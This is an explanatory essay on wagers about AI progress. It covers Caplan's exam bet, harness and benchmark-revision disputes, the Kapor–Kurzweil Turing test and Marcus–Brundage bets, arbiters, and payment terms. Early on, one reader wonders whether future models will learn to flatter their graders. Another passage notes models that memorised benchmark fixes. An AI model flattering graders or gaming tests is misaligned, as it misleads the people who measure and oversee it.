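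Some readers objected to Caplan's grading standards. On the newer exam, he asked whether people who want to do the most good with their money should fund a universal basic income. He took off five of the fifteen points, partly because GPT-4 hadn't said that the purpose of an experiment would be to persuade supporters that the policy is misguided. One reader said this penalized the AI for disagreeing with Caplan's politics. Another wondered whether future models would learn to flatter their graders.

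The complaint is partly fair, since an economist who disagreed with Caplan might have given that answer full marks. But the bet was explicitly about Caplan's exams and grading, and his students also have to work out what he wants. Barnett can also appeal to Tabarrok, who had already claimed that existing AI could beat most of his and Caplan's economics students. That claim prompted Caplan to test ChatGPT. Caplan had more reason than Barnett to object to Tabarrok as judge, but he agreed to it.

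#### Where the bet stands

GPT-4's two As did not settle the bet, because the terms require six exams. In March 2023 Caplan declined to concede and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which is about right if an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020), which covers all his bets, was at one point January 2025. His chance of winning was 7% in a market listed on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The formal deadline is more than two years away.

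### The software around the model

Caplan's terms specify how often the AI may take an exam, but not what instructions it gets or what software runs it. One reader noticed that Caplan's "true, false and explain" format made GPT-4 give its verdict before doing any reasoning, and suggested having it list the relevant points first. This could change the score even with the same model and questions.

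The harness, the program that connects a model to a test, matters more on longer tasks. It shows the model each question or situation, carries out the model's replies, and controls which tools the model can use. It also controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. This is called context management, and it is important because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. After a few hundred moves in a game, the harness may have to summarise or drop the early ones.

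ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to discover the rules as they go. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no company's models, and 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

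If Ana had bet that a model would score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026, she would win with one harness and lose with the other. Requiring independent testing wouldn't settle the bet, because ARC Prize reported both scores. A rule about dates wouldn't settle it either, because ARC Prize published both on the same day.

Ben could say that ARC Prize itself uses the Standard score to compare models, and that a company's own software might suit this kind of puzzle especially well. Ana could reply that OpenAI's customers care about the whole system, and that withholding its memory features is like making a mathematician work without paper. The Next Web took a position similar to Ben's in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The title goes too far, because the harness can't solve anything without Astra.

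The Standard harness is clearly fairer for a bet on which company has the best model, but Ana has the better argument when the bet is on what AI can do by a certain date, as long as the extra features are general and not hints about these particular puzzles. OpenAI's statement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" is true of the system with those features. Bettors who can't predict which harnesses will exist could agree to use the one the test's owner treats as its standard for comparisons, or to accept the highest score the owner verifies.

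### Benchmarks that change during a bet

The test itself can also change. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of a wider update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By September, Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

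Suppose Ana and Ben had bet in July 2025 on whether a model would score above 80% on "FrontierMath Tier 4", and a model solves 36 of the 43 problems in the corrected set. For simplicity, assume that all 43 were among the original 50 problems, with the same answers, and that the model gets no credit for the other seven.

| Rule | Score that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 36 out of 50, or 72% | Ben wins |
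| Latest version | 36 out of 43, or 84% | Ana wins |
| Void if the test changes | None | Nobody pays |

The advantage of the original version is that Ana and Ben could both consider it when they agreed on the odds, and nobody can make it easier or harder later. But it still contains the errors. If the test would accept no correct answer to the seven missing problems, even a perfect mathematician could score only 86%, so nobody could meet a 90% threshold. Epoch also keeps most of the problems private, so Ana and Ben would have to rely on Epoch to run the old set.

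Using the latest version of the test avoids known errors, but it lets whoever maintains the test affect the outcome of the bet. Epoch might have replaced the faulty problems with harder ones, which would have hurt Ana's chances. It is also unclear whether "latest version" includes a completely new edition.

A clause that voids the bet if the test turns out to contain errors probably favours the sceptic. People have the most reason to look for errors once strong models are failing only a few problems, and by then the optimist may be close to winning. A test that no model comes close to passing gets less of this scrutiny, so the clause would cancel many of the optimist's wins while leaving the sceptic's intact.

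SWE-bench Verified had a similar history. It gives a model real problems from software projects and runs automatic tests on the model's fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, whereas the APPS tests, as Barnett had discovered too late, could accept wrong ones. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

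These two faults push scores in opposite directions. The faulty tests affect at least 82 of the roughly 500 problems, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time could still lose up to about 16 percentage points. A model that had memorised the official fixes could pass those tests. Correcting the tests would therefore help a model that hadn't memorised the fixes, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of one that had, so a bettor who switched to a corrected version would still need a rule on contamination.

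OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured coding ability well. If other companies agree and stop reporting scores, a bet that requires a published result could fail because nobody runs the test. The bettors could name a successor such as SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding problems, but OpenAI audited that one too, in 2026. A score of 80% on a successor also wouldn't mean the same as 80% on SWE-bench Verified, because the tests differ in difficulty.

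Ana and Ben could compromise by adapting Caplan and Barnett's terms, which replace flawed exams and cancel the bet only if too many are flawed. They could keep the original FrontierMath problems, drop any that Epoch later finds faulty, and cancel the bet if they drop more than a fifth. Seven out of 50 is 14%, so the bet would stand and Ana would win with 84%. If the limit were a tenth, they would have to cancel.

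## Who decides the outcome

Even when a bet is carefully worded, someone has to compare the wording with what happened and name a winner. For example, if Ana and Ben agree to drop faulty problems from a benchmark, they still need someone to decide which problems are faulty.

The loser often decides the outcome by conceding. Barnett and Besiroglu each conceded their 2026 bet without waiting for a ruling. In May 2017 Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners conceded to Warren Buffett, who had bet in 2008 that the S&P 500 index would outperform hedge funds. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Seides blamed the index's "unexpected" performance, which was about average historically. Even with poor excuses, a concession is convincing because it is against the interest of the person who makes it. But a bettor can't count on a concession from an opponent who interprets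 the terms differently.

A named arbiter can rule when the parties disagree. Averbakh could have done so on Levy's chess ending, and Tabarrok can on Caplan's exams. A single arbiter is quick to consult but may die, lose interest or develop strong opinions about AI over ten years. A panel reduces that risk but is harder to assemble. Scott Alexander's bet on AI-generated pictures also relied on judges.

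The parties can instead stage an event that settles the bet, as Levy did in Toronto and Tromp did in London. The result is hard to dispute, but someone has to organise the event and pay for it, and the strongest program may not take part, as happened with Zen.

On a prediction market, the platform's procedure settles the question for many strangers at once, and sometimes the judge is also a trader. Manifold's *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* depended on when its creator got a single AI to do more than five of the tasks on his list without much work on the prompts. He promised to keep less than 50 units of play money in the market and to publish the AI's answers on request, which limited the temptation to cheat. In November 2025 he ruled that an AI had met this standard before 2026. Relying on his opinion was reasonable because the question was about tasks *he* cared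 about, but it would be a poor way to settle a bet between him and someone else.

### What an arbiter's mistakes cost

Ana and Ben could leave their publisher out of the criterion and ask their editor, at the end of 2030, whether AI translates novels as well as professionals do. The criterion would then match the proposition almost exactly, and Ana could no longer lose the bet because the publisher was timid. But she would have to predict the editor's judgment as well as the technology's progress.

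Suppose Ana is 80% sure that AI will be good enough. She risks $300 to win $100, so with a perfect judge she expects to gain $20. If the editor reaches the right answer only 90% of the time, whichever answer that is, Ana's chance of winning becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

This is just below her break-even probability of 75%, and she should now expect to lose $4.

Three editors would help if they made their mistakes independently. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, which raises Ana's chance of winning to 78% and makes the bet profitable again. If all three disliked machine prose, they would tend to make the same mistakes and would be hardly better than one editor.

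Precise wording avoids most of this uncertainty. MacAskill and Moll need almost no judgement to compare an official GDP figure with a threshold. But no statistic measures the quality of a translation, and a precise substitute may fail in a way neither party expected. The sensible compromise is to write exact rules for the problems the parties can foresee and let someone they trust decide the rest. Two well-known bets on AI combine these approaches in very different proportions.

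### The Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test bet

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that judges exchange typed messages with people and computers, and try to tell which are which. A computer that the judges couldn't reliably tell from a person would count as having human-level intelligence. Turing left open how long the conversations should last and how skilled the judges should be.

The first wager on the Long Bets registry is between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus. Kurzweil thinks a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor thinks none will. Under Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The phrase "By 2029" in the registered sentence is ambiguous, but the detailed rules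 give Kurzweil until the end of that year.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published those rules, which he had prepared in consultation with Kapor:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or send someone, and together they choose the third member. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation picks a person with a middle position.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants, or foils, who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.
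3. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours altogether.
4. The computer and the foils all try to seem human, and any of them may invent a life story.
5. Each judge then declares every candidate human or machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. At least two judges must declare it human, and its median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. (The median is the middle one of the three judges' ranks.)

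#### A worked example

Suppose the foils are Dora, Emil and Faye, and the first and third judges declare the computer human. It has met the first condition. These are the rankings:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dora | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Emil | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Faye | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median is above Faye's but below Dora's and Emil's, so it fails. If the third judge had found the computer slightly more human than Dora and swapped their ranks, the middle two, the computer's median would have risen to 3, level with Emil's. Ties count in the computer's favour, so this one judge's change would have made it pass and won Kurzweil the bet.

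The ranking condition is also difficult for an excellent machine. If the computer were so good that the judges might as well rank the four candidates at random, it would meet this condition only 56% of the time. It has to rank in roughly the top half, and a perfect imitation of a person has no advantage over the real people. (Ties lift the figure above 50%.)

#### How the trials combine

Each session consists of at least three trials, and each trial has its own interviews and votes, so a session takes at least 72 hours of interviewing. The published rules don't specify how to combine the trials into one result. For the perfect imitation, counting only the ranking condition and treating the trials as independent, the chance of passing a three-trial session is

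- 92% if it needs one successful trial
- 59% if it needs two
- 18% if it needs all three.

Kurzweil could argue that one success is enough, because under the rules a computer that meets both conditions has passed. Kapor could reply that there would be little point in requiring three trials if one lucky success settled the matter. Kapor's reading is more natural, but it leaves open whether the computer needs two successes or three. The committee can write detailed procedures, so it can presumably fill the gap. If Kurzweil and Kapor then vote for their own interests, the third member will decide. It would be much better to settle this question before the first interview, when nobody knows which rule favours whom.

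Extra sessions help Kurzweil because he wins the bet if a computer passes before 2029 but doesn't lose it if one fails. He, any other committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call an early session, and whoever calls it chooses the computer. A committee member who calls one has to find the money for it, and the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final session in 2029. If the perfect imitation needed two successes out of three trials, it would have a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions, again on the ranking condition alone.

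#### Humans by the standards of 2001

Judges, foils and committee members must all be biological humans as people understood the term in 2001. They may not be genetically enhanced beyond that year's level, and no machine, implanted or external, may enhance their intelligence. Without this definition, the committee might have to decide whether a person with a computer in their brain counts as human.

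Read literally, the bet's definition of a human excludes nearly everyone, because most people now use computers to help them think. The committee will probably apply it only during the test, so that a judge can't ask a chatbot for trick questions and a human foil can't get one to write replies. That would still allow judges to use what they have learned since 2001. A judge in 2029 may have talked to chatbots for years and know their habits, which would make the test harder for the computer than Kurzweil could have known when he made the bet.

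The rules are less exact about who the judges should be. Kapor wrote in 2002 that a computer could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it", and Kurzweil's case for the test depends on the judge being competent. Yet the rules only require the committee to use its best judgement when choosing judges. Three researchers who study language models would be much harder to fool than three people chosen at random. The choice of human foils also matters, because dull or evasive people would help the computer rank higher.

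Kurzweil and Kapor can amend the general rules by agreement, and the committee can do so if either man is unavailable. They can make changes only if the rules are inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intention. This is a good safeguard against changes made just for convenience, but "unfair" is broad enough to cover most complaints. If one of the men can't serve on the committee or name a substitute, the foundation tries to find someone who represents the views he expressed in 2002. That person would have to guess what he would have thought of AI systems that didn't exist then.

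#### Why the 2025 study doesn't settle the bet

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence of an artificial system passing a standard three-party version of the test. Participants chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, they chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly more or less often than they chose the real person. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23%.

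These were not trials under the bet's rules, since no committee had chosen the judges or foils. The bet also gives each judge two hours with the computer, 24 times as long as these judges had, and the judge doesn't have to divide that time between two conversations. A judge could return to a story from the first ten minutes and look for contradictions, or spend an hour on the smells and physical sensations that Kapor thinks a machine can't learn about from books.

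The judging task also differs. Participants in the study had to choose which of two candidates was human, so the AI could win because the person seemed odd. A judge in the bet gives a separate verdict on each of the four candidates and may call them all machines.

Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, that the result owed a lot to tricks. He pointed out that without its persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, ChatGPT lost even to ELIZA. But ELIZA won by only two percentage points. Kurzweil's rules also allow a persona, since the computer may invent a history and could hardly pass as human without one.

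The study suggests that a computer could meet the ranking condition, at least with casual judges, since GPT-4.5 beat the people it competed with. It gives little idea of how GPT-4.5 would have done after two hours with an expert.

Kurzweil has declined to claim an easy victory before. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of such dubious claims.

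#### Where the bet stands

The Long Bets page still showed no winner in April 2026. Forecasts favour Kurzweil. On Metaculus, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in October 2025, with 525 forecasters. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. The Manifold market resolves YES only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so its traders have to consider both whether the test will take place and whether a computer would pass it.

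The risk that nobody holds the final test session is serious, because Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, whatever the reason. The rules assume a session that year, but somebody has to recruit the judges and foils and run at least 72 hours of interviews. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* says the registry's website was effectively unusable for several years, and recommends winding the registry down. If the foundation neglected the session, Kurzweil could pay for one himself before the deadline, preferably before December.

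### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI, with a short list of tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe how the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake and others raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet next to Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test wager, as Marcus had wanted, but Musk didn't reply.

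Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI two months earlier, accepted a later version. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer similar questions, including about things the text only implies.
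3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert. Joining together code from existing libraries doesn't count.
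7. Write books of Pulitzer Prize quality, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar quality under the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel quality under the same condition.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. In that case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They later warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from these odds. Both have promised to donate the same amounts whatever happens, so the result only affects who picks the charity.

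Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need expert ability and four test the most proficient humans. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

An AI that could do the first six tasks would still need two of the last four, which are the hardest, to reach the threshold of eight. The proofs are the easiest of those four to judge, because a computer can do much of the checking. Even if an AI did that task, Brundage would still need it to produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay or a Nobel-quality discovery. A close result would therefore most likely depend on literary or scientific taste.

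#### What the judges may decide

Marcus and Brundage gave a panel of judges broad discretion. The judges can consult whomever they like, take months to decide, and determine how general the AI has to be. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is fine, because even a talented person has to learn how screenplays work before writing one.

The terms include a feasibility clause, so an untried task can still count if the cost would be modest. Marcus and Brundage suggest a guideline of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, or $10 million and almost two years of one person's work for all ten tasks.

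The clause works well for legal briefs. Early in 2028 the judges could take a system from 2027, give it some cases and have lawyers read the results. It is much less useful for the Nobel-quality discovery, since the only convincing way to show that an AI could make one is to have it make one. Scientists may also need years to recognise a discovery's importance, which is longer than the few months the judges have. It is also unclear how ten weeks of expert help fits with "little or no human involvement". Building the software around the model should probably count as preparation, while telling the model which hypothesis to test should not, but the judges will have to decide that themselves.

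Marcus and Brundage's readers found other gaps. One complained that a single legal brief without fabrications could be a fluke, which would leave the bet open to cherry-picking. The terms require reliability for novels and code but don't mention it for briefs. Another reader said that 10,000 lines of code could mean anything from a fairly routine website to the core of an operating system, and couldn't think of a way to specify the difficulty without being too specific about the program.

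Marcus was asked, in effect, what an AI should say about films whose endings people dispute. He answered that he did not expect machines to be magic, and that if he were a judge, which he stressed he was not, he would be happy with an answer that gave the considerations on each side. The best argument for giving judges discretion is that a sensible person would accept such an answer, even though it might be wrong according to a fixed answer key.

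The panel could limit its own discretion by adopting a reader's proposal for judging the books and screenplays. The judges would read unfamiliar works without knowing who wrote them, and the AI would succeed if they grouped its work with the prizewinners. This removes any prejudice against machines, but it could be too lenient if the AI only had to succeed once, so the judges would still need to decide how many works to read.

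The terms of Marcus and Brundage's bet name no judges and require only that both men agree on them. Kapor and Kurzweil let the Long Now Foundation break a deadlock over the third member of their committee, but Marcus and Brundage published no such fallback. If they leave the choice until 2028, each will know which opinions he needs the judges to hold, and either could delay the result by rejecting every candidate.

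#### Changes after signing

Marcus and Brundage also amended two of the tasks, specifying that the biographies and obituaries should match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. Before this, a competent paragraph might have counted as "brief" and "engaging", so the amendment probably helps Marcus.

The mathematics task changed more. It originally covered *arbitrary* proofs, some of which rely on whole areas of mathematics that nobody has yet put into symbolic form, so an AI might first have had to translate hundreds of pages of other people's work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics or need only a limited number of extra pages to connect to them. They list that limit as "TBA". The AI would have to succeed on all 20 papers,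 drawn from different areas, and the judges would have the final say.

This helps Brundage by removing a nearly impossible demand, but requiring success on all 20 papers is still strict. An AI with an independent 95% chance on each paper would succeed on all 20 only 36% of the time, and one with a 99% chance on each would do so 82% of the time. One badly written paper could therefore make the AI fail the task, unless the judges used their discretion to excuse it.

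Amendments like these affect the value of the bet even when both sides consider them clarifications. With $22,000 at stake, a change that raises Brundage's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $220 to his side and costs Marcus's side the same. The two sides did not change the odds to compensate. That seems reasonable for a friendly bet whose original wording was unworkable, but parties with more at stake should date each change, keep the old text and agree on whether the odds still hold. Outsiders need this record too. One reader linked to a Manifold market on the bet and was told that it followed an earlier version of the terms.

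#### The count so far

Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025, when 54 people had made forecasts. Marcus still thinks he is far ahead, and wrote on 2 September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Posters in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quoted his first reaction to GPT-6 Astra, in which he said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks, and that he was curious whether Astra could make progress. Neither Brundage nor any judge seems to have published a count in 2026.

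Marcus's count is the opinion of a party to the bet, and it may apply a stricter standard than the bet does. He counts what AI has solved, but the feasibility clause covers what AI could do with a million dollars and ten weeks of work. Perhaps nobody has spent that much testing whether an AI can follow films.

The video-game task is probably the easiest for Brundage to dispute, because of Astra's scores on the game-like puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Marcus called success on that test impressive but doubted it would carry over to open-ended real-world problems. The judges could reasonably agree with him for now, since small puzzle games are a narrow sample of "almost any new video game". They could also ask to see Astra play twenty commercial games before deciding.

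### Decisions by prediction platforms

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage can discuss an unclear phrase in their bet directly. Traders on a public platform can't renegotiate a contract with thousands of strangers, so they depend on whatever procedure the platform has for interpreting it.

*Time* magazine's choice of Person of the Year for 2025 shows how much the procedure can matter. People had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at its rival Kalshi. The options included "AI" and individuals such as Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia. In December *Time* named the "Architects of AI", a phrase that nobody had anticipated. Both those who had bet on AI and those who had bet on the industry's leaders claimed to have won.

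*Erin Lockwood parses the confusion over the winning bets* recounts that Kalshi and Polymarket both decided that "AI" had not won. Kalshi paid the people who had bet on Huang, but Polymarket did not. Two people who made the same prediction could therefore have got opposite results, depending on which platform they used.

Polymarket settles disputed contracts by a vote among holders of a digital token. This brings in people from outside the company, but token holders may have money on the contract, and those with more tokens can have more influence. Kalshi decides internally and, according to Lockwood, has no formal system for resolving disputes. It promises to follow each contract's terms and a set of "dedicated rules" that it doesn't specify. A company can be more consistent than a crowd, but traders can't check this if they don't know the rules.

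Both rulings on Huang are defensible. He helped build the AI industry, so a group award to its architects plausibly includes him. But sharing an award with a group is not what most people would expect winning "Person of the Year" to mean. More precise wording, such as a rule that a named person wins if *Time* honours a group they belong to, would have helped only if whoever wrote it had thought of a group award. Even then, someone would have had to decide who the architects were.

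Lockwood compares these contracts to credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults. Their terms are long and detailed, yet the industry still needs committees to interpret them. When Greece retroactively changed the terms of its bonds in 2012, a committee ruled that this counted as a default-like event, and the payments followed. The committees include representatives of banks on both the buying and the selling side, much as Kapor and Kurzweil each have a seat on their committee.

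Subjective judgment is central to settling contracts on awards and Turing tests, but a contract on a published GDP figure leaves little to interpret. Lockwood therefore goes too far in concluding that subjectivity is at the heart of settling all such contracts. Contracts on AI fall anywhere between these extremes. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a market on the Kapor–Kurzweil test, lets the site's moderators agree on an answer or cancel the market if the result is ambiguous. Traders there are betting partly on how well a computer converses, partly on what Kurzweil's committee decides and, if the committee's result is unclear, on a few moderators whom neither Kurzweil nor Kapor chose.

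## Payment, early concession and cancellation in long bets

The loser of a long bet may have to pay ten years after agreeing to it, and by then one party may have died, gone broke or lost touch with the other. *Long Term Bets* (2019), a blog post with predictions as far off as 2050, describes three ways to handle this. Friends can confirm the terms by email and trust each other to pay. People with more money at stake, or less trust, can put both stakes into an investment account that goes to the winner. Strangers can use Long Bets, which also reviews the terms, but the foundation that runs it keeps half of the investment returns. If each side stakes $200 for 30 years, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return, the foundation ends up with 41% of the money.

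MacAskill and Moll's bet on 15% growth relies on trust. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, nobody puts money in escrow (held by a third party), so everyone can use their money until the bet is settled. Andrew Ho, one of the sceptics, could owe $200,000 (in August 2026 dollars), and his opponents have only his reputation to assure them that he would pay.

Some long bets include terms for a bettor's death. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky runs to the end of 2044, and *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* cancels the stakes if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before then, though backup adjudicators will still name a winner.

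The platform hosting a bet's question can also disappear. One reader of Vasco Grilo's offer to bet on superintelligence pointed out that Metaculus might close before 2029 or reword the question that decides the bet. If the question vanished, it could never resolve, and Grilo could claim the money. He was willing to add a term that cancels the bet if the criteria change, unless both sides want to continue.

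### Why a sincere believer may refuse

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe have another reason not to bet on it, because if they are right, they may be dead when the money is due. Those who expect AI to make everyone rich have a milder version of the same problem, since an extra $500 would hardly matter to them by then.

Let *w* be the value of a dollar if the bettor wins, as a fraction of its value if they lose. The break-even probability becomes

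own stake ÷ (own stake + *w* × other party's stake).

In Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet, the opponent risked $1,500 to win $500. To break even, the opponent needs a 75% chance of winning if money keeps its value, 86% if a dollar is worth only 50 cents when they win, and 94% if it is worth only 20 cents. In the last case, someone who is 90% sure of winning should expect to lose the equivalent of $60, so they can turn down the bet and still be sincere about their forecast.

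Even an opponent certain of winning might decline the bet. One reader of the offer complained that the opponent would lock up money for eight years to earn 33% (about 3.8% a year), less than an index fund would probably return. The complaint applies only if the opponent sets the $1,500 aside, but an opponent who doesn't needs to be confident of having the money in 2030.

Barnett had a partial answer because his milestones fell well short of AGI, so a winner would probably have time to spend the money. The opponent who took the 2030 bet said he was predicting frightening progress by the deadline, not a sudden takeoff, and mainly wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously. His *w* was probably close to 1. Another reader wondered whether the small number of takers showed a gap between what people believed and what they said. It might have, but the bet was also a bad one for anyone with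 a low *w*.

### Payment in advance

Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this in their bet on the end of the world, announced in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he can still spend the $100 beforehand.

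Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world hasn't ended as long as biological humans are still running around on the Earth's surface. If everything looks normal, neither man can argue that an AI is deceiving everyone or that life is a simulation. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he would have trouble collecting. If Caplan dies of a more ordinary cause, his heirs can claim the money. Yudkowsky's heir takes on the debt if the inheritance is more than $200.

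These payments are the same as those of a 13-year loan. Doubling $100 over 13 years takes a real interest rate of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year, and Caplan said he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at a real rate of 3%, he would have owed only about $147 in 2030. That loan would have been better for him whatever probability he gave to the end of the world, so his acceptance of the bet is weak evidence of that probability. He also asked Caplan to mention another motive, which was that he strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

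The interest rate also affected how confident Caplan had to be. If he could have earned 2% a year elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $129, so he would have needed a 65% chance of collecting the $200. At 5%, it would have grown to $189, and he would have needed a 94% chance.

Bettors can make this clearer by agreeing on the interest separately. Someone offered to take $50,000 from Grilo and return $75,000 if AI couldn't automate the job of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The $75,000 was the original sum plus a fifth, with 4.5% annual interest for five and a half years. Leaving out the interest, the person stood to keep $50,000 or lose $10,000, and so needed only a 17% chance of winning to break even. Grilo declined because the sum was a large part of his savings and he wanted a higher interest rate, as he thought stocks might grow by about 10% a year.

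#### Colbourn's two bets

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accepted much steeper terms. In 2024 Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo €20,000 plus inflation, a return of about 21% a year. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in exchange for $500 plus inflation in 2030, a return of at least 19% a year.

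Caplan added that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would borrow as much as they could and enjoy their final years, and he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. Colbourn's situation shows why someone with that expectation might not borrow heavily. Lenders had refused him a mortgage because he had no steady income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise or he might lose his collateral. He put the chance of doom at about 60%, which left a 40% chance of having to live with the debts. He also wanted the bet with Grilo to draw attention to the danger, which a bank loan wouldn't do.

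A sceptic who pays in advance has to worry about getting the money back, since the other party expects to be dead and has little reason to save. Escrow would defeat the purpose of paying in advance. If Colbourn had put €20,000 in escrow to reassure Grilo, he and PauseAI would have had €10,000 less to spend before the end than if there had been no bet. A house would be better security because its owner can keep using it, but Colbourn had heard that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

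### Besiroglu's two-year contracts

Besiroglu described another remedy in *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), two weeks before he and Barnett published their offer. It lets people bet on a distant event and settle up much sooner:

1. They agree on the claim, the stakes and the odds.
2. After a fixed period, each privately tells a trusted intermediary what odds they would now give. The intermediary announces both answers at once.
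3. Either of them may then end the bet. They average the two answers, and the person whose side the average has moved towards gets a payment in proportion to the movement.
4. Each must also accept new bets from the other at the odds they have just reported, on either side of the question.
5. If the bet continues, they repeat the procedure after another period, until they settle or the event decides it.

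His example used periods of five years, while the offer to Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents used two.

Suppose two people bet $500 each at even odds that AI will reach some milestone by 2030. Two years later, the sceptic reports a 40% chance and the optimist reports 80%. The average is 60%, which is 10 percentage points above the 50% implied by the original odds. In the simplest version of Besiroglu's rule, the sceptic pays 10% of the $1,000 pot, or $100.

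The optimist could try to get more by reporting 90% while still believing 80%. This would raise the average by 5 points and earn him another $50. But the sceptic could then make him take a new bet at 90%, in which he risks $900 to win $100. If his real estimate of 80% is right, he would lose $100 on average. A new bet half that size would cancel the gain from lying, so the parties need to allow follow-up bets of more than half the original pot.

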